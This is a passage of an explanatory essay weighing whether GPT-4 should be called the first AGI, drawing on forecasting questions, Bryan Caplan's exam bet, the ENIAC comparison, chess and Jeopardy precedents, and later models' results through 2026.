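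GPT-4 met none of the four conditions on a strict reading and three on a generous one. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). That left only the video game condition unmet.

The Metaculus question was still open in mid-2026, when the median forecast was September 2027. A 2026 model could have met all four conditions without closing the question, which closes only when somebody demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it can meet them. Developers may not have tested their models on the 1980s video game that the conditions include.

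The question's title did change to refer to the first "weakly general" AI system, and a separate question with harder conditions now covers the first "general" one. This is probably the best evidence that people lowered the status of an old standard. But Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2023) shows that the new title was already in use in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. No system had met the conditions by then, so the title can't have been changed to deny GPT-4 a label it had earned.

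### An economist's bet

ChatGPT got a D on a labour economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In January 2023, Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would do much better by the end of January 2029. The bet is too late to count as a standard from before 2020, but it predates GPT-4. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett chooses the AI, which must get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms.

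GPT-4 took the same midterm two months later and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. Caplan writes in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that this would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B in three years. He first suspected that his blog post about the exam had got into the training data, but friends assured him that there was no new training data. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reports that he then tried GPT-4 on an exam he had written for autumn 2023, and it got the top score, 74 out of 90.

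On the first exam, GPT-4 got full marks on both questions about what a particular economist had argued. But it got 3 out of 10 on a question of basic supply and demand, which asked whether car mechanics' wages would rise if the government licensed them and the quality of their work stayed the same. Its grade also depended a great deal on who wrote the exam. An economist at the University of Rochester had a reader give GPT-4 nine questions from a second-year course there, and *GPT-4 Fails Economics* puts its score at 4 out of 90.

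It isn't clear that GPT-4 would have won the bet for Barnett. If its chance of an A on each exam was *p*, its chance of getting at least five out of six was

6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

which is 66% if *p* is 0.8 and 42% if *p* is 0.7. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, graded the first exam himself, also gave it an A, and wrote that he was not yet sure current AI was good enough to win.

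Caplan kept the terms of the bet and changed only his forecast, and he now gives himself a 10–15% chance of winning. But the bet was about exams, and neither man had said that an AI that did well enough on them to decide the bet would be AGI.

### Whether critics moved the goalposts

GPT-4 did not fully meet any of the standards for AGI above, but the complaint has some merit. An AI researcher in 2015 who saw an hour of GPT-4 writing programs, explaining jokes and answering questions about contract law might well have called it AGI.

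But she would probably have assumed that a machine that could do all this could also remember her the next day and learn a new job within a few months. After learning that it couldn't, she could have taken back her verdict without changing what she meant by AGI. Similarly, if a blood test for a disease comes back positive in many healthy people, doctors stop relying on it, and nobody accuses them of changing the definition of the disease.

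People had also asked for harder tests long before GPT-4. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) describes critics who found the Turing test too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world, and wanted more demanding ones. Davis warns in a chapter for the OECD that exams can mislead when machines take them, because exams are meant to distinguish between people or to check whether a person is fit for something. When Caplan announced his bet, before anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had used GPT-4, a reader asked whether an AI's exam results would mean anything.

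Some critics may have raised their standards for AGI since then. The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of this in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus helped write the definition on which GPT-4 scored 27%, but he now relies on ten requirements from a bet he made, several of which Forrester says sound more like superintelligence. The criticism may be fair, but GPT-4 was nowhere near meeting the earlier definition either.

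People have lowered the standard for AGI as well as raised it. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals "across domains" by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But the first stage of its scale, which it says GPT-6 Astra has reached, requires a system to be effective only within one domain and under close supervision, and a good narrow system could come close to meeting that requirement.

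Shane Legg, who suggested the term for Goertzel's book, has been more consistent. He now calls a machine that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do "minimal AGI", which is close to how he and Goertzel described AGI before. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives it even odds of arriving by 2028, so he doesn't think GPT-4 qualified. His test is severe, and nobody applies it to humans. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system would have to search it for months without finding a weak point.

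### The comparison with ENIAC

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also predict that decades from now, people will recognise the models of 2023 as the first true examples of AGI, just as they now recognise the ENIAC of 1945 as the first true general-purpose electronic computer.

John Mauchly and Presper Eckert designed ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate firing tables for the US Army's guns. To find out how far a shell will fly, you can calculate its position and speed a fraction of a second after firing, use those to calculate the next ones, and continue until the shell hits the ground. A machine that does this has to carry out steps in order, repeat them, and check each time whether the shell has landed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that these three abilities (sequences, loops and conditions) made ENIAC general-purpose. With enough time and memory, a machine with all three can do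 any calculation that any other computer can.

The Differential Analyzer, an earlier machine made of shafts and spinning discs, could also work out the path of a shell, but it could solve only equations of that general kind. ENIAC's operators could give it a completely different problem by rearranging its cables. They soon used it for work on the hydrogen bomb, and later for weather forecasts.

ENIAC was also a very bad computer by later standards. It broke down often, its main memory held only 20 ten-digit numbers, and setting it up for a new problem could take days. Nobody thinks this made it less general-purpose. A machine can be general and still be slow, unreliable and short of memory, so listing GPT-4's mistakes is not enough to show that it wasn't general.

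Another weakness of the comparison with ENIAC is that GPT-4 has no equivalent of the theory behind general-purpose computers. "General-purpose" has had an exact meaning for computers since Turing's work in the 1930s, so engineers could be sure that a bigger and more reliable ENIAC could do any calculation. More memory would have let GPT-4 learn more in one conversation, but running it a thousand times faster would not have reduced its mistakes in base-9 arithmetic.

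Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention a mathematical result that several neural networks, stacked in the right way, can do the same calculations as any given computer program. This doesn't fill the gap, because the result is about networks that somebody could build, and GPT-4 was one particular network with fixed weights. Similarly, knowing that a laptop can run any program doesn't help us judge the one it is running.

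### Which computer was first

ENIAC's claim to be the first computer is weaker than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest, because at least three earlier machines also have some claim.

| Machine | Working by | Electronic? | Programmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konrad Zuse's Z3, Berlin | 1941 | no, it used telephone relays | yes, from punched film, but without conditions |
| Atanasoff–Berry Computer, Iowa | 1942 | yes | no, it only solved sets of linear equations |
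| Colossus, England | 1944 | yes | partly, with switches and plugs, for codebreaking |
| ENIAC, Pennsylvania | 1945 | yes | yes, with conditions |

In 1973 an American judge declared ENIAC's patent invalid, partly because he found that Mauchly and Eckert had got the basic idea of an electronic digital computer from John Atanasoff, whom Mauchly had visited in 1941. Colossus hardly figured in the argument for decades, because the British government kept it secret until the 1970s. In 1998 a computer scientist showed that even the Z3 could in principle do any calculation, using a clumsy trick to make up for its lack of conditional branching.

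Most historians still call ENIAC the first computer, but only with the adjectives "general-purpose" and "electronic". If you drop "general-purpose", Atanasoff's machine comes first, and if you drop "electronic", the Z3 has a good claim. Historians mostly agree on what each machine could do, but they disagree about which abilities matter most for being a computer.

The first AGI could easily have the same problem. On the permissive definition, it was GPT-3 or something earlier. GPT-6 Astra is a later candidate. When OpenAI launched it in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to that model (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI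 didn't make this a formal claim in its launch materials.

Brockman and the *Noema* essay can't both be right about which system people will call the first AGI, and neither prediction is impartial. Brockman runs the company that made GPT-6 Astra, and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay, is a vice president at Google, which made one of the models it discusses.

The *Noema* prediction is about what people will think in several decades, so it is also too early to check. But most of the people who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived were talking about that year's models, which is weak evidence against the prediction.

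Even if the prediction comes true and historians in 2060 call GPT-4 the first AGI, that may not show much. They might have studied it closely and found abilities that everybody missed in 2023, in which case today's sceptics would be wrong about GPT-4. But they might just be using a looser definition, or picking the most famous model from roughly the right period.

### Chess and *Jeopardy!*

Sceptics also argue from history. In the 1950s, some founders of AI thought that a machine that played chess well would have reached the core of human thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

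Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't hold a conversation. Hofstadter had been wrong to think that chess at that level required general intelligence. He could admit this without changing his idea of general intelligence, since Deep Blue obviously didn't have it.

IBM's next famous machine, Watson, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This looked more like general intelligence than chess did, because the questions covered almost every subject and were full of puns. But Adams and colleagues point out that Watson wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flyer would have known. Engineers would also have had to reprogram it before it could work in, say, insurance, which Adams and colleagues compare to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

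Before Watson appeared on *Jeopardy!*, an IBM video promised a system that people could apply to "all sorts of applications". The AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes this in *AGI Progress Report* and says Watson and the Go program AlphaGo led some people to think AI was further along than it was. He thought people were making the same mistake about language models, and that AGI might be 50 or 100 years away. That estimate now looks much too long, but his point about Watson is still good.

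In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in one Turing test contest that it was human, according to Wikipedia. It pretended to be a 13-year-old boy, which gave it an excuse for not knowing things.

The usual lesson is that success at one task is poor evidence of general intelligence, however much intelligence people need for it. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to conclude much from GPT-4's bar exam result alone. But the lesson applies less well to GPT-4 than to Deep Blue or Watson, because GPT-4 at least partly succeeded when given other kinds of tasks, which the two earlier systems could not do at all.

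A sceptic could reply that GPT-4's tasks were less varied than they look, because almost all of them involved answering text with text on subjects that people have written about at length. This fairly describes what GPT-4 did best. Its results were much worse when it had to cope with new rules or finish a long job, where it couldn't rely as much on what people had written.

Later successes look even less like chess. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that these systems run on the same large language models as other AI products, and that nobody had trained them specifically on the subjects of the questions. The best ones do have extra components, such as several models that debate each other, so they fall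 between a general system and one built for the task.

### GPT-4 as it looks from late 2026

GPT-4 did no better than guessing on a math competition for tenth-graders. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score (AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026)). In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

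Later models can also operate a computer, which GPT-4 could not do on its own. According to Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task.

GPT-4 can be seen as an early member of the same class as its successors. They are built in much the same way, so perhaps GPT-4 already had whatever is essential and they have more of it. Their progress certainly counts against the prediction that language models would never get far beyond GPT-4.

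A precursor to AGI isn't necessarily AGI, just as a first-year medical student isn't a doctor, even if she later becomes an excellent one. Unlike the student, GPT-4 didn't develop into its successor. OpenAI trained new models, and GPT-4 kept its faults. If GPT-6 is AGI, that shows GPT-4's makers were on a promising path, not that they had already built AGI in 2023.

The later results are more useful as evidence about GPT-4's failures. Later language models got nearly everything right on maths competitions and visual puzzles typed out as text, the kinds of test on which GPT-4 scored poorly. Some of those models may have had more practice, but the format can't have been the main obstacle, even though someone defending GPT-4 could argue that such tests suit human minds better than language models. GPT-4 lacked something that the later models have, and one likely candidate is the ability to work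 through a problem at length, checking and correcting its own steps.

The most spectacular achievements are the least useful tests of general intelligence. Almost no human could prove the Riemann hypothesis, so ordinary general intelligence can't require it, and GPT-4's inability to prove it doesn't count against the model. GPT-4's trouble with puzzles that most adults solve in half a minute is much more serious.

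Later models still lack some of the abilities that GPT-4 lacked. Epoch AI, a research group, had several 2026 models play part of the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. The models scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21, and hardly improved with practice. Newer models may do better, but the argument that GPT-4 wasn't AGI because it couldn't learn from experience may also apply to the models tested.

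We should also avoid judging GPT-4 by comparison with its successors. It can still do what it could do in March 2023, so if it met a definition of AGI when it came out, it still does. ENIAC, likewise, is still a computer even though laptops are far more powerful. If it now seems obvious that GPT-4 wasn't AGI, we should check whether we have learned something about it or just got used to better machines.

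### Definition, evidence and label

Old documents are evidence of what people meant by human-level or general AI, and they make it hard to claim that GPT-4 was AGI in the sense the field's founders had in mind. They can't show that this sense is the best one, since people in 2005 could have asked for too much or for the wrong abilities.

Whichever definition of artificial general intelligence you prefer, the failed predictions about chess should make us more careful about inferring wider abilities from an exam score, and the success of later models makes it harder to blame GPT-4's failures on the tests.

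People might later call GPT-4 AGI only because the term's meaning has changed. In 1940 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, but within a generation the word nearly always meant a machine. If "AGI" comes to mean any machine that can attempt whatever task you describe to it, people in 2060 will be right to say that GPT-4 was AGI. But they will mean something different by it from what Nilsson or Goertzel would have meant, and the new definition won't settle Ana and Ben's disagreement about what GPT-4 could do.
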